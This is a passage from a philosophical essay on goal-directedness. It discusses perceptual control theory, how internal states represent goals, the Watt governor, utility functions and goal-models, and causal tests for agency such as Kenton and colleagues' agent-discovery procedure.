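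The heating example shows what Powers meant. When the cold front arrived, the temperature at the sensor changed by half a degree while the heating rose by two-thirds. If the sun shines on the thermostat, the sensor will stay near 20 °C and the rest of the room will get cold. The loop stabilises its input, the temperature at the sensor, so it stabilises the room's temperature only as far as the input tracks it.

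Powers thought that a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) had misled a generation of life scientists on this point. It showed an arrow marked "input" entering the comparator from outside. Readers took the arrow for a sensory stimulus, but it was the reference signal, which engineers draw as an input because a machine's user sets it. Powers held that an organism generates its own reference signals, so on his theory the goal always lies inside the organism. The 1943 essay was inconsistent about whether it does.

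Most loops receive their reference signals from higher loops. A higher loop sends a lower one a new reference signal rather than a command to act, and so determines what the lower loop must sense before it stops correcting. The steady-state formula shows why a direct command would work badly. If a higher system added two degrees of heating to make the room two degrees warmer, the lower loop would respond as it does to any change in *d*, by cutting its own heating, and the room would end up only a tenth of a degree warmer. Raising the reference signal by two degrees would warm the room by 1.9 degrees.

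Cziko's *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives fever as a biological example of such a change. A person with a rising fever shivers and reaches for blankets although her temperature is already above normal, because the reference temperature has gone up. When the reference comes down again, she sweats until her body has cooled. An infected desert iguana cannot heat itself internally, so it moves closer to a lamp. The person and the iguana warm themselves by different means, as one would expect if a higher reference signal can recruit different lower loops.

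Powers proposed eleven levels of perception in humans, from the intensity of a sensation up to the highly abstract. Cziko illustrates them with a man walking to a shop to buy a newspaper. Asking why he does this leads to higher levels, first his wish to check share prices and then his plans for retirement, while asking how leads to lower ones, such as reaching the shop, picking up the paper and moving his legs. Yin ends the upward series at what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called essential variables, such as blood sugar and body temperature, which an organism must keep within limits to stay alive. Their reference values can be innate. Yin gives the example of neurons in the brainstem whose built-in firing rate serves as the reference for blood pressure.

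Cziko's chapter describes a demonstration meant to show the levels. A volunteer holds her arm straight out and agrees to drop it to her side as soon as she feels a push. When the experimenter pushes her hand down, she pushes back for a fraction of a second, even though she intends to move her arm in that direction. On Powers's theory, the lower loop is still holding the arm at its old position until the higher loop changes the lower loop's reference signal. The result fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that a fast reflex resists the push before a slower voluntary movement begins.

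### The test for the controlled variable

If organisms control what they sense, an observer needs a way to find out which of their perceptions they are controlling. A man carrying a sofa into a house changes the sofa's position, but he also tires himself and wears out his shoes. Powers's test uses the fact that a feedback loop cancels disturbances only to the variable it controls.

1. The experimenter picks a variable that the organism might be controlling, such as the position of the sofa.
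2. She works out how much a particular disturbance would change that variable if the organism did nothing to oppose it.
3. She applies the disturbance, keeping it mild enough for the organism to cope with.
4. She compares the actual change with the predicted one. If they are about equal, she rejects the variable and tries another. If the actual change is much smaller, the variable is a candidate.
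5. She checks that the organism can sense the variable. When she blocks its view, or whichever sense it is using, the resistance should disappear.

In Yin's version of the sofa example, someone offers to carry the sofa. A man who wanted exercise would refuse, while a man who wanted the sofa in the living room would accept. The second man would object, though, if the helper took it back to the van.

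Powers tried the test in the laboratory. A participant held a control stick and watched four short bars on a screen. A separate random signal pushed each bar up and down, and the participant could see these signals only through their effect on the bars. The stick moved all four bars by the same amount, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked the participant to choose any one bar and hold it still.

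To find the chosen bar from the data, he calculated how much each bar should have varied if the movements of the stick had been unrelated to its disturbance. He then compared this expected variance, *V*exp, with the observed variance, *V*obs, by means of a stability factor:

*S* = 1 − √(*V*exp/*V*obs)

An *S* of zero means the bar moved as much as expected, so nobody was controlling it, and a negative value means it moved less. For controlled bars, *S* was typically between −4 and −9, so they moved between a fifth and a tenth as far as they would have without control. For the other bars, *S* was between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the chosen bar with cardboard, the participant lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

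He then asked participants to hold constant something other than the position of a bar. The request baffled most of them at first, but they found they could do it, for example by keeping two bars level with each other while both moved up and down. The test identified the difference in height as the controlled variable. This matters for the hierarchy because the relation between two bars is a more abstract perception than the position of one.

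In simpler runs with a single bar, the stick's movements mirrored the invisible disturbance, usually with a correlation above 0.99 in magnitude, but their correlation with the visible bar's movements was normally below 0.1. Cziko reports one run on a later version of the task in which the correlations were −0.996 with the disturbance and 0.179 with the bar. In another run, a computer model of a control loop reproduced a person's movements with a correlation of 0.986.

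In the cardboard experiment, the participant cannot control the bar without seeing it, so his hand movements depend on what he sees. The correlation between bar and hand is still low, because the hand's position reflects errors accumulated over time and because the bar moves little when control is good. Cziko therefore goes too far in taking the low correlation as strong evidence that what the participant sees does not directly cause what he does. However, a low correlation could easily lead experimenters to discard as irrelevant the variable that a person is controlling.

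Powers also warned, from the same experiments, that the response of a high-gain loop to a disturbance reveals very little about the controller, because *o* nearly equals *r* − *d* and *G* barely affects the relation. A plot of heating against the weather, for example, would have a slope of −0.95 for a gain of 19 and −0.99 for a gain of 99. When Powers changed the connection between stick and bar to a curved one, the participants' movements followed the inverse of the curve, though most of them noticed no difference. An experimenter could mistake this inverse curve for a law of human response when it is a property of the apparatus.

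In an animal version of the test, Yin trained six hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and raised the average number of presses per pellet from 5 to 10 and then to 20. The rats pressed faster, and the rate at which pellets arrived stayed roughly constant. Yin concludes that the rats were controlling the rate of reward, and argues that standard reinforcement models would predict less pressing when each press earns less. The experiment was small, and an economist might say instead that hungry rats have a steady demand for food and press as much as they need to meet it. Adding free pellets would test the idea more directly. Powers's equations predict that pressing will fall as the free supply rises and stop when that supply equals the reference rate, and he cites earlier animal research consistent with this.

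### Criticisms and replies

Chapanis, a leading engineering psychologist, wrote in 1961 that the servo-model, which treats a person as an automatic control device, was a "greatly oversimplified inadequate description of certain restricted aspects of man's behavior", and proposed calling it an analogy. Powers replied that the analogy ran in the other direction, because engineers built automatic controllers to take over tasks people had been doing, such as adjusting a valve to keep a meter at a chosen reading. The engineers had to study what the human controller did in order to copy it.

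This answers the objection that the theory is only an analogy, but not the objection that it is too narrow. The precise results come from tasks in which someone holds a bar or a knot in place. Cziko extends the theory to a mother who flies across the country to her sick son because staying at home would disturb her perception of herself as a good mother. Nobody has measured the reference signal or the gain of that loop, and at this level the theory mostly restates the common-sense explanation of her behavior.

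Many movement researchers think the brain also predicts disturbances and calculates the right action in advance. One reason is that a feedback loop with delayed signals must keep its corrections small. Yin replies that such calculations would require knowing the masses of the limbs, the properties of the muscles and much else, all in real time, and that feedback makes them unnecessary. He explains anticipation as a change in the reference signal. For example, a person who has learned that a tone precedes a puff of air blinks at the tone. Blocking a part of the brain called the red nucleus abolishes this learned blink but leaves the reflex blink intact. Yin infers that a higher system adjusts the reflex's reference signal. But that system must use the fact that the tone comes before the puff, so his explanation still seems to need prediction within the hierarchy. Engineers often combine prediction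 with feedback, as in heating systems that measure the outdoor temperature and raise the heat before the room cools.

Fast movements are a harder case for the theory. If an experimenter pulls the prey away after a cuttlefish has begun to shoot out its tentacles, the cuttlefish misses, which suggests that feedback does not guide the strike. Yin answers that any control system fails when a disturbance is too abrupt, and that a pigeon in a hurricane may move much like a rock. He is right that one failure doesn't show that there is no loop. But if every failure counts as an overload, no result could count against control. Experimenters could avoid this problem by moving the prey at a range of speeds. A strike under feedback control should correct for slow movements and begin to miss at some higher speed, whereas a strike aimed in advance should miss by whatever distance the prey has moved since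 the launch.

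## What makes an internal state represent a goal

Adams's account depends on the claim that the position of a thermostat's dial represents 20 °C. A complete physical description of the dial could give its angle and say where its electrical contact sits without mentioning temperature. Some further fact must make the position represent a temperature, and specifically 20 °C rather than 17 °C.

The metal strip inside the thermostat is an easier case than the dial, because its position carries information about the room's temperature. It fits a definition by the computer scientist Allen Newell, which Bechtel quotes in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. X designates Y, relative to a process, if the process's behaviour depends on Y when it takes X as input. The comparator takes the strip's position as input, so its behaviour depends on the room's temperature. The dial does not fit this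 definition, because the condition it stands for may not exist yet, and nobody could learn from the dial alone that the boiler had broken down.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, distinguishes *descriptive* representations, which are correct when the world matches them, from *directive* representations, which serve to bring about a condition and are satisfied when it comes to hold. In a thermostat, the position of the bimetallic strip is descriptive and the dial setting is directive. Shea adds that producing a directive representation would be pointless if its condition already held. This fits an arm reaching for a cup better than a thermostat, whose dial setting still matters once the room is at 20 °C because disturbances would otherwise change the temperature.

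A state can be both descriptive and directive. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations, and her example is the honeybee's dance, which corresponds both to where the nectar is and to where the other bees then fly. The cut-out in an electric kettle seems to be a mechanical example. Steam heats a metal strip until it snaps open, and the snap both registers that the water has boiled and switches off the power.

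Whether a state is descriptive or directive depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Shea thinks it is too simple to call a state descriptive if the world causes it and directive if it causes changes in the world. When a person raises an arm, the command to the arm muscles also reaches systems that tense the legs and trunk to keep her upright. These systems act before any feedback from the arm arrives, so they are using the command as a sign that the arm is about to be up. The command causes movement in both cases, but it is directive for the arm and descriptive for the balancing muscles.

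### The role in the comparator

On the simplest theory, what the dial represents depends on how the comparator uses it. The dial's position represents 20 °C because that is the temperature at which the strip's position would match it and the error would disappear. This explanation holds regardless of who made the thermostat or why. It also applies to goals that are never reached. If the boiler is too small and the room stays at 16 °C, the error would still disappear only at 20 °C.

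A mis-set dial is a harder case for this theory. If the owner means to choose 20 °C but turns the dial to 25 by mistake, the thermostat's goal seems to be 25 and the owner's 20. But suppose the ring of printed numbers has slipped, so that the pointer is at 20 when the dial's contact is in the place for 17. The comparator does not use the printed numbers, so on this theory the dial represents 17 °C. Suppose instead that the ring is in place but the strip has aged, and at 17 °C it bends as far as it should at 20. The room again settles at 17 with the pointer at 20. An engineer would say that the strip now misrepresents the temperature and the dial is fine. The comparator's role cannot support this diagnosis, because the comparator responds only to the difference between the positions of the strip and the contact, which is the same in both thermostats.

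Even in a thermostat with no fault, the role may not pick out a single temperature. The proportional heater with a gain of 19, for example, settled at 19.25 °C with its dial at 20. Its rule for the heating, *o*, at room temperature *q* is

*o* = 19(20 − *q*)

which is the same as

*o* = 19(19.25 − *q*) + 14.25

The second equation describes a controller that aims at 19.25 °C and always adds 14.25 degrees of heating. Both equations give the same heating at every room temperature, so the loop's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either. The comparator's output is zero at 20 °C, which is a reason to prefer the first. But a manufacturer could reasonably label that dial setting 19.25 °C, since rooms usually settle at that temperature. Integral control avoids the ambiguity because it settles only where the error is zero.

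### Design, selection and learning

We need a standard for how each part of a thermostat should work before we can say which part is at fault, and the obvious source is the part's history. The makers designed the dial so that setting it to 20 would bring about 20 °C. If the ring has slipped, the setting fails to do what they designed it to do, and if the strip has aged, the strip fails instead. This standard also allows for the underpowered boiler, since a part can have a purpose that it never achieves. Millikan argued that a state can represent something even if it has never carried information about it. Bechtel illustrates her view with an instrument designed to detect radiation leaks. Its alarms represent leaks even if no leak ever occurs and every alarm is false.

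In animals, natural selection and learning can play a part similar to a designer's. Shea's theory starts from *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly in varied circumstances and that have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by their contribution to the organism's survival. An internal state has a condition as its directive content if it carries information about that condition and if its bringing about the condition helps directly to explain how the system performs its task functions.

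Appealing to tasks also helps determine whether a state represents something nearby or something further out in the world. The dial setting tends to bring about a certain temperature in both the room and the strip. People install thermostats to warm rooms, so the room's temperature is the better candidate for what the setting represents. Bechtel reasons similarly about cells in the frog's retina. They fire when any small dark shape moves across their field, but he takes them to represent bugs because the frog uses their firing to catch bugs.

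Shea's version handles unreached goals less easily than Millikan's. It requires a correlation between the state and the condition it represents, but in a house with an underpowered boiler, turning the dial to 20 °C does not make 20 °C more likely in January. A defender could reply that the temperature does vary with the dial in milder months or at lower settings. This reply works because all the dial's positions operate in the same way. It helps less with a goal that is the first of its kind and is never achieved.

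The historical approach also makes goals depend on the past, which some find hard to accept. A thermostat that came together by accident in a scrapyard would regulate temperature as well as one from a factory, but its dial would at first represent nothing. Shea accepts this kind of result for simple systems, and adds that even brief interaction with the environment begins to establish task functions.

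Appealing to function creates a more serious problem for Adams because it brings back the circle that Garson pointed out, in which goals explain functions and functions explain goals. Selection can break the circle by explaining functions without mentioning goals, but Adams would then have to give up the theory he was trying to build, which explains functions by goals. His conditions for goal-directedness could survive this. Shea avoids the problem because his theory does not use goals to explain functions.

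Ernst Mayr's view that an evolved program directs a process to its end belongs with these historical theories, since natural selection produced the program. As Okasha replied, Nagel's objection to this view concerned only how people recognise goals. But there is another reason to doubt that such a program represents the goal. Shea distinguishes a directive state for an outcome, such as getting sugar, from one for the means, such as moving the right hand to a certain place. The pins on a music box's cylinder control every note, yet nothing in the box represents the finished tune as something to be achieved. A tadpole's genes may likewise direct the steps of its development without any part of them representing a frog. Selection could still give the genes the function of producing frogs, but a further argument is needed to show that they contain a state that represents that outcome.

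### Structural correspondence

A map represents a country partly because the relations between its points match the relations between places. If one dot is closer to a second than to a third, the same is true of the towns they mark. The positions on a thermostat's dial are similarly in the same order as the temperatures, which suggests that this match might explain what the positions represent.

A structural match explains very little by itself, because such matches are too easy to find. Shea's example is a group of macaques ranked by dominance. If each macaque is paired with an arbitrary object, some relation among the objects will mirror the ranking, even if it is only the relation of being paired with a higher-ranking macaque. Similarly, sliding the dial's printed ring by three degrees preserves the order and spacing of the settings, so structure alone doesn't determine whether a position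 stands for 20 °C or 17 °C. Shea therefore requires that the system use the correspondence. A thermostat's comparator uses one dial position at a time and never relates one to another, so by this standard the order of the positions contributes nothing to what they represent.

The rat hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate each other. Before a rat sets off, its place cells often fire in a sequence that corresponds to the route it is about to take. If, as Shea supposes, the rat chooses a short route by choosing a short sequence, it relies on the match between the links among cells and the distances among places. Shea counts the links as descriptive because the rat does not arrange the places.

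He then imagines how the rat might follow its route. The cell for the next location becomes active as a target, some mechanism computes how its activity differs from that of the cell for the rat's present location, and the rat moves to reduce the difference. The same cell could then represent "I am at this place" at one moment and "move to this place" at another. The example is hypothetical, but it suggests that the theories explain different things. The cell's role in the comparison explains why its activity represents a goal rather than a fact, while its correlation with a location, and how learning has used that correlation, explain which place is the goal.

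Structure is most useful for goals that nobody has achieved before. An architect's blueprint can represent a house that is never built, because its lines stand for walls just as they do in blueprints that builders have followed. Shea's definition allows for this because it requires a set of representations to bring about the relations they depict, but does not require each one to succeed. He found few simple examples in the brain, though he mentions Chris Eliasmith's neural model of solving a puzzle by moving discs between pegs. The target arrangement of discs in that model is arguably a directive representation of this kind. A chemist's idea of an element that does not exist might also combine parts that have worked elsewhere, but Shea's theory does not establish this because he sets aside human beliefs and desires.

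### Explicit and implicit goals

If representing a goal requires this much, many apparently purposeful systems may not represent goals. Some philosophers therefore distinguish two kinds of goal-directedness. A system is *explicitly* goal-directed if it represents a goal state and uses that representation to produce its behaviour. It is *implicitly* goal-directed if its causal organisation makes its behaviour converge on an outcome from a range of starting conditions, whether or not anything in it represents that outcome. Implicit goal-directedness is close to what Nagel tried to define in terms of persistence and plasticity.

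A system's explicit goal can differ from the outcome it converges on. In the thermostat with the aged strip, the explicit goal is 20 °C, if the makers' design fixes what the dial represents, but the room converges on 17 °C. A man who intends to write a novel and never starts has an explicit goal but does not converge on a finished book. Neither kind of goal is the same as an evolutionary function. A moth that returns to a lamp however often someone brushes it away converges on an outcome that did not benefit its ancestors.

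A causal definition has to exclude the marble in the bowl without appealing to representation. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as transient attractors, states towards which an organism's movements and sensations tend for a time. They derive standards of success and failure from how the organism maintains itself rather than from its evolutionary past. The marble would then have no goal, because reaching the bottom of the bowl does nothing to maintain it. A thermostat would also have no goal of its own, which separates this approach from the cybernetic tradition.

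### The Watt governor

The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines is the most disputed case. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that it regulates an engine's speed without representing anything, and proposed it as a model of how minds might work. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the flywheel's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how much to adjust the steam valve, adjusts it and starts again. Watt's governor doesn't go through these steps. The flywheel turns a spindle with weighted arms hanging from it, and a linkage connects the arms directly to the valve.

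Many people first think that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, and Bechtel defends this view against van Gelder's four objections. One objection is that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that the word does not matter if the explanation relies on one thing standing in for another. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the linkage could use. Van Gelder also objected that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but says that the angle represents the speed because it correlates with the speed and the valve uses it.

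Van Gelder's third argument was that even the correlation fails, because the arms lag behind the engine. The equation for their motion shows how. Let φ be the angle of the arms from the vertical, *s* the speed of the spindle, *l* the length of the arms, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* a measure of friction. Dots mark rates of change over time, one for the velocity of the angle and two for its acceleration. Then

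φ̈ = *s*² cos φ sin φ − (*g*/*l*) sin φ − *r*φ̇

When the arms are out and steady, φ̇ and φ̈ are zero and the equation reduces to cos φ = *g*/(*ls*²), so each speed has its own angle. Arms 30 cm long settle at about 48° when the spindle turns at 67 revolutions a minute and at about 59° when it turns at 76. If the engine suddenly speeds up from 67 to 76, the arms stay near 48° for a moment, so their angle misrepresents the speed.

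Bechtel does not think this matters, since representations can be late or inaccurate. This reply is better than trying to recover a perfect correlation by solving the equation for *s*. The solution shows that the angle, its velocity and its acceleration together fix the speed at every moment, but the linkage moves the valve according to the angle alone. If a representation is a state that some other part uses, the angle is the representation, and it lags behind the speed.

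Van Gelder's fourth argument, which he considered the deepest, is that the arms and the engine continuously determine each other's behaviour, and that this relationship is too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something that it also helps to change. The thermostat's strip affects the room that it registers, so if mutual influence ruled out representation, it would rule it out for the sensor in every closed feedback loop.

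Bechtel's case that the angle represents the current speed seems sound, but it doesn't settle whether the governor represents a goal. The computational governor stores a desired speed. In Watt's governor, the angle describes the current speed and perhaps also directs the valve, like the strip in the kettle, but neither role makes it represent the desired speed. The best candidate is the linkage, whose length fixes which valve opening goes with which angle. If an engineer could make the engine run faster or slower by changing that length with a screw, there would be much the same reason to say that the screw represents a goal as there is for a thermostat's dial. The case is weaker for a linkage of fixed length, which helps determine the speed at which the engine settles much as the shape of the bowl helps determine where the marble settles.

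It is also unclear which speed the linkage would represent. A heavily loaded engine needs more steam, so the arms must settle lower, which they do only at a lower speed. If the arms settle at 48° under a heavy load and 59° under a light one, the spindle runs at 67 and 76 revolutions a minute respectively. The governor has no comparator in which an error falls to zero, so nothing inside it makes either speed the right one. The governor looks like an implicitly goal-directed system whose goal is at most a range of speeds.

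### The form of a goal

A goal state can be a region of values instead of a single value. Many thermostats switch the boiler on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, and make no correction between those temperatures. A region can also cover several variables at once, as it does for an animal's essential variables.

Economists and decision theorists usually represent goals by a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. An agent facing uncertainty chooses the option with the highest average utility. A utility function specifies more than a set point does. Suppose one heating plan will certainly bring a room to 18 °C, and another has equal chances of 20 °C and 15 °C. If utility is minus the square of the distance from 20, the first plan scores −4 and the second −12.5. If utility is 1 within half a degree of 20 and 0 elsewhere, the first scores 0 and the second 0.5. Both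 functions are highest at 20 but rank the plans in opposite order, so a set point of 20 is not enough to determine which plan is better.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define a goal more generally as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an *experience* is a sequence of actions and observations. Such an ordering can express goals that an average score for single experiences cannot. For example, someone who likes variety may prefer an even mix of riverside walks and town walks to always taking either. If each kind of walk has a fixed score, the average for the mix cannot exceed the higher score. One could score whole months of walking instead, but the scoring function would be more complicated.

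Amir and colleagues' main proposal is that a goal also determines how an agent divides up the world. If a person only wants to reach the park, all routes there are equivalent to her. If she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from the rest. Amir and colleagues call a class of distributions that are equivalent for a goal a *telic state*. They argue that the descriptive and evaluative sides of an agent's model of the world emerge together, whereas standard models of reward-driven learning define the possible states first and then attach rewards to them. This is a plausible account of which distinctions people bother to make, but it does not make the descriptions themselves depend on the goal, because a street passes the café whether or not anyone wants coffee.

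Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, suggests replacing utility functions with goal-models, which are like world-models but represent how an agent wants the world to be. He admits that the idea is unfinished, partly because he does not know exactly what a world-model is. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function can score almost any possible world, but usually by simple features such as how much people consume. Someone building a great cathedral, by contrast, has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but might be unable to say how far a given cathedral falls short or how to weigh a chance of building one cathedral against a chance of building another.

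Such a goal is a partial description, which may specify the proportions of a church's nave but leave the colour of its doors open. It can still guide action by feedback if the builder can tell which of two small changes brings the building closer to the ideal. The builder does not need a score for every possible building. *On Goal-Models* compares the process to a rocket that keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

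Ngo thinks this works best when the agent is already close to the goal. A chief executive can steer a company along a steady path, but a school student who wants to become a chief executive must first choose among plans by how likely each is to succeed. He suggests that the criteria for such choices come from another control process, in which people keep their lives consistent with ideas of themselves such as "I'm a good person". This resembles the top of Powers's hierarchy. Such a process would explain why some plans never appeal to a particular student. But several different careers may fit her idea of herself equally well, and she still needs a way to rank distant outcomes to choose among them.

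## Testing whether behaviour depends on the goal

An internal state can represent a goal without affecting what the system does, like the dial of the thermostat whose boiler ran on a timer. The usual test of whether behaviour depends causally on a goal representation is an *intervention*, which means setting one variable from outside, leaving the rest of the system alone, and looking for changes elsewhere.

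Let *g* be the goal representation, *s* the sensed state of the world and *b* the system's behaviour. In a goal-directed system, behaviour is a function of both:

*b* = *f*(*g*, *s*)

The behaviour then changes the world, and the world changes *s*, which closes the loop. Intervening on *g* means overriding whatever normally determines it and fixing it at a new value, while leaving the sensor and the function *f* alone. In a *goal-substitution test*, an experimenter does this and checks whether the behaviour changes to bring about the new goal.

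A working thermostat passes the test. If someone turns the dial from 20 °C to 17 °C, the boiler stays off until the room has cooled to 17 °C and then holds it there. A disconnected thermostat fails because turning the dial changes nothing. A thermostat whose metal strip has jammed in its 15 °C position also fails, even though the boiler still responds to the dial. The boiler runs constantly with the dial at 20 or 17 and stays off with the dial at 12, so the room never settles at the temperature set on the dial. The experimenter should therefore try several values of *g* and check what temperature the room reaches, as well as whether the boiler responds.

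### Why correlation is not enough

An observer who cannot turn the dial might look for the dependence in records of the room's temperature and the boiler's output. Such records can be very misleading. Suppose that an unheated house would be coldest at six in the morning and warmest at six in the evening. Its heating uses integral control and changes by five degrees an hour for each degree of error. With the dial at 20 °C, the loop goes through this daily cycle:

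| Time | Temperature without heating (°C) | Degrees added by heating | Room temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 5.7 | 14 | 19.7 |
| 6 a.m. | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Noon | 6.3 | 14 | 20.3 |
| 6 p.m. | 12 | 8 | 20.0 |

The room is at exactly 20 °C both when the heating is strongest and when it is weakest. Over the whole day, the correlation between room temperature and heating is zero, although each affects the other at every moment. The correlation between the heating and the unheated temperature is −0.999, although the controller has no outdoor sensor.

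The correlation between the heating and the error is zero because this controller makes the error proportional to the heating's rate of change, and a quantity that ends the day where it began has no correlation with its own rate of change over that day. If *x* is the heating, integrating *x* times its rate of change over the day gives half the difference between the final and initial values of *x*², which is zero.

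In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) proves this result and shows that the pattern also appears when disturbances are irregular. He simulated an integral controller for 1,000 seconds with a fixed reference signal and a disturbance that varied smoothly but randomly. The correlation between the controller's output and the controlled variable was 0.002, while the correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999. Powers had found a similar pattern in people holding a bar still on a screen.

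Many statistical methods for inferring causes from observations assume *Faithfulness*, roughly the principle that causally connected variables are correlated unless the structure of the causal graph implies otherwise. Defenders of the assumption consider it too unlikely that two causal effects will cancel exactly for this to matter. In a control loop, however, the controller produces the cancellation. Kennaway points out that neither collecting more data nor slightly changing the loop's parameters will remove it.

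More detailed records help only up to a point. An observer who plotted the room's temperature against the heating throughout the day would see an ellipse, which reveals a relationship that the correlation misses. But when Kennaway studied the voltage and current of a capacitor, which have the same mathematical relationship, the pattern disappeared once the voltage varied irregularly and the samples were far enough apart. Incomplete measurements can also hide a relationship. In Kennaway's controller, the output and the disturbance add up exactly to the controlled variable. When he left out a part of the disturbance that made up a tenth of its variance, the correlation between this sum and the controlled variable fell from 1 to 0.13. The loop had kept the controlled variable so steady that it varied much less than the omitted part of the disturbance.

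Correlations are more informative when the goal itself varies. In another simulation, Kennaway varied the reference signal independently of the disturbance, and the controlled variable followed the reference signal with a correlation of 0.998. Even a correlation this high would not prove that the variable depends on the goal. If a tenant read a thermometer every hour and turned a disconnected dial to match it, the dial and the room temperature would agree almost perfectly. Turning the dial to a different temperature would show that the room does not follow it.

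It also matters which variable the experimenter changes. If she tries to set the room's temperature directly, perhaps with a fan heater, the thermostat will counteract the change. A more powerful heater will work, but only by pushing the controller outside its normal range. Changing the reference signal avoids both problems.

### Stored goals, consequences and history

Behaviour can depend on a goal in at least three ways. It can depend on the *stored goal*, which the goal-substitution test examines. It can depend on the *expected consequences* of acting, so that the system would act differently if the same action had different effects. And it can depend on the *history* of selection, design or training that gave the system its goal.

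*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a thermostat to separate these kinds of dependence. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat does not adapt. In a cold room it still switches the unit on, which makes the room colder. The sweating reflex fails in the same way when an experimenter makes sweat heat the room. The thermostat's behaviour depends on its stored goal but not on the consequences of switching the unit on. It also depends on how the thermostat was designed, since designers who had known that the unit would cool the room would probably have built a different one.

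A stored goal can also differ from the outcome that past selection favoured. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is a constant light intensity, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps, but that its function is to maintain a steady oxygen supply. *Goal attributions in biology* suggests that the real benefit is probably avoiding predators, but accepts that the goal and the function can differ. On either view, a lamp could draw the plankton to a depth where they get no benefit.

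### Adapting to changed consequences

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for acting, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit probably is one, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

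Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. In an ordinary causal graph of this situation, an arrow runs from the mouse's decision to its position, and another from its position to its *utility*, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

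Kenton and colleagues give each of these three variables a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for the decision is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for its position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for its utility is the probability that the cheese is on the right. An experimenter can change these mechanisms. If she reduces the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, choosing left becomes better, and a mouse that knows about the change will switch. The graph should therefore have an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule. It should also have one from the ice's mechanism, because a mouse that knew it usually slid the wrong way should switch too. A smaller change may not reveal the dependence. If the cheese is on the right 60 per cent of the time, choosing right still has a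 higher probability of success than choosing left, 0.55 compared with 0.45.

The arrows between mechanisms run from the results of the decision back to the decision rule, opposite to the arrows between the ordinary variables. Effects still come after their causes, because the mouse has to learn about the change before it can adapt. Kenton and colleagues suggest placing the mouse in the same situation many times so that it can learn from earlier rounds.

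Their procedure for finding agents works as follows:

1. The experimenter takes two variables at a time, holds all the others fixed and changes one of the pair. If the other responds, she draws an arrow to it. She does this for mechanisms as well as ordinary variables.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, she takes the ordinary variable that belongs to the changed mechanism and cuts its effects on anything further along. The mouse still responds to the cheese's mechanism, since getting cheese has no further effects in this graph. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to the ice.
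3. She then cuts the effects of the variable whose mechanism responded. If the mouse's decision no longer affects its position, it has no reason to adapt its decision rule to anything.
4. She labels an arrow *terminal* if the response survived the cut in step 2 and disappeared after the cut in step 3. A terminal arrow leads from the mechanism of something the agent values for its own sake to the mechanism of a decision.

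The procedure identifies getting cheese as what the mouse values and choosing a direction as its decision. Its position is only a means.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right graph under five assumptions. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form a connected group, separate from those of other agents. Agents must maximise expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter has done to the mechanisms. They must also break ties in a fixed order, so that they change their rule only when they have a reason to. Only the mechanisms of decisions may have incoming terminal arrows. Finally, the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend in any way on the variables before it. A real mouse will sometimes make the worse choice, and no experimenter has that much control over a real environment. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find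 decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions.

The assumption about terminal arrows matters most philosophically, because it means that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. This is close to the definition of agency that Kenton and colleagues propose. Their proof supports using the procedure to find agents as they define them, but gives no independent reason to accept that definition.

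On their definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, but a thermostat together with the process that created it is. Similarly, when developers train a program by reward and then stop, the training process generally counts as an agent and the resulting policy does not, because only retraining would adapt the policy to new consequences of its actions. A trained program should be an exception if it would change its plans on learning of the new consequences, as a person would. Adams's conditions, by contrast, count the thermostat alone as goal-directed. Both accounts predict the same behaviour from the thermostat in each experiment, so they differ only over which experiment matters.

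The adaptation test also does not show how a system adapts. One mouse might work out that the cheese has moved and choose left to get it. Another might repeat whichever turn has most often led to cheese. After enough rounds both would go left, but only the first mouse would be guided by a representation of cheese.

### Changing the value of the food

Psychologists can separate these possibilities by experiment. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. (This is the psychologist Christopher Adams, not the philosopher Frederick Adams.) They ran the experiment twice, once with the two foods on separate days and once with them alternating within each session. They then made one group of rats ill after eating the earned food,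 which gave those rats an aversion to it. They gave a control group an aversion to the free food instead.

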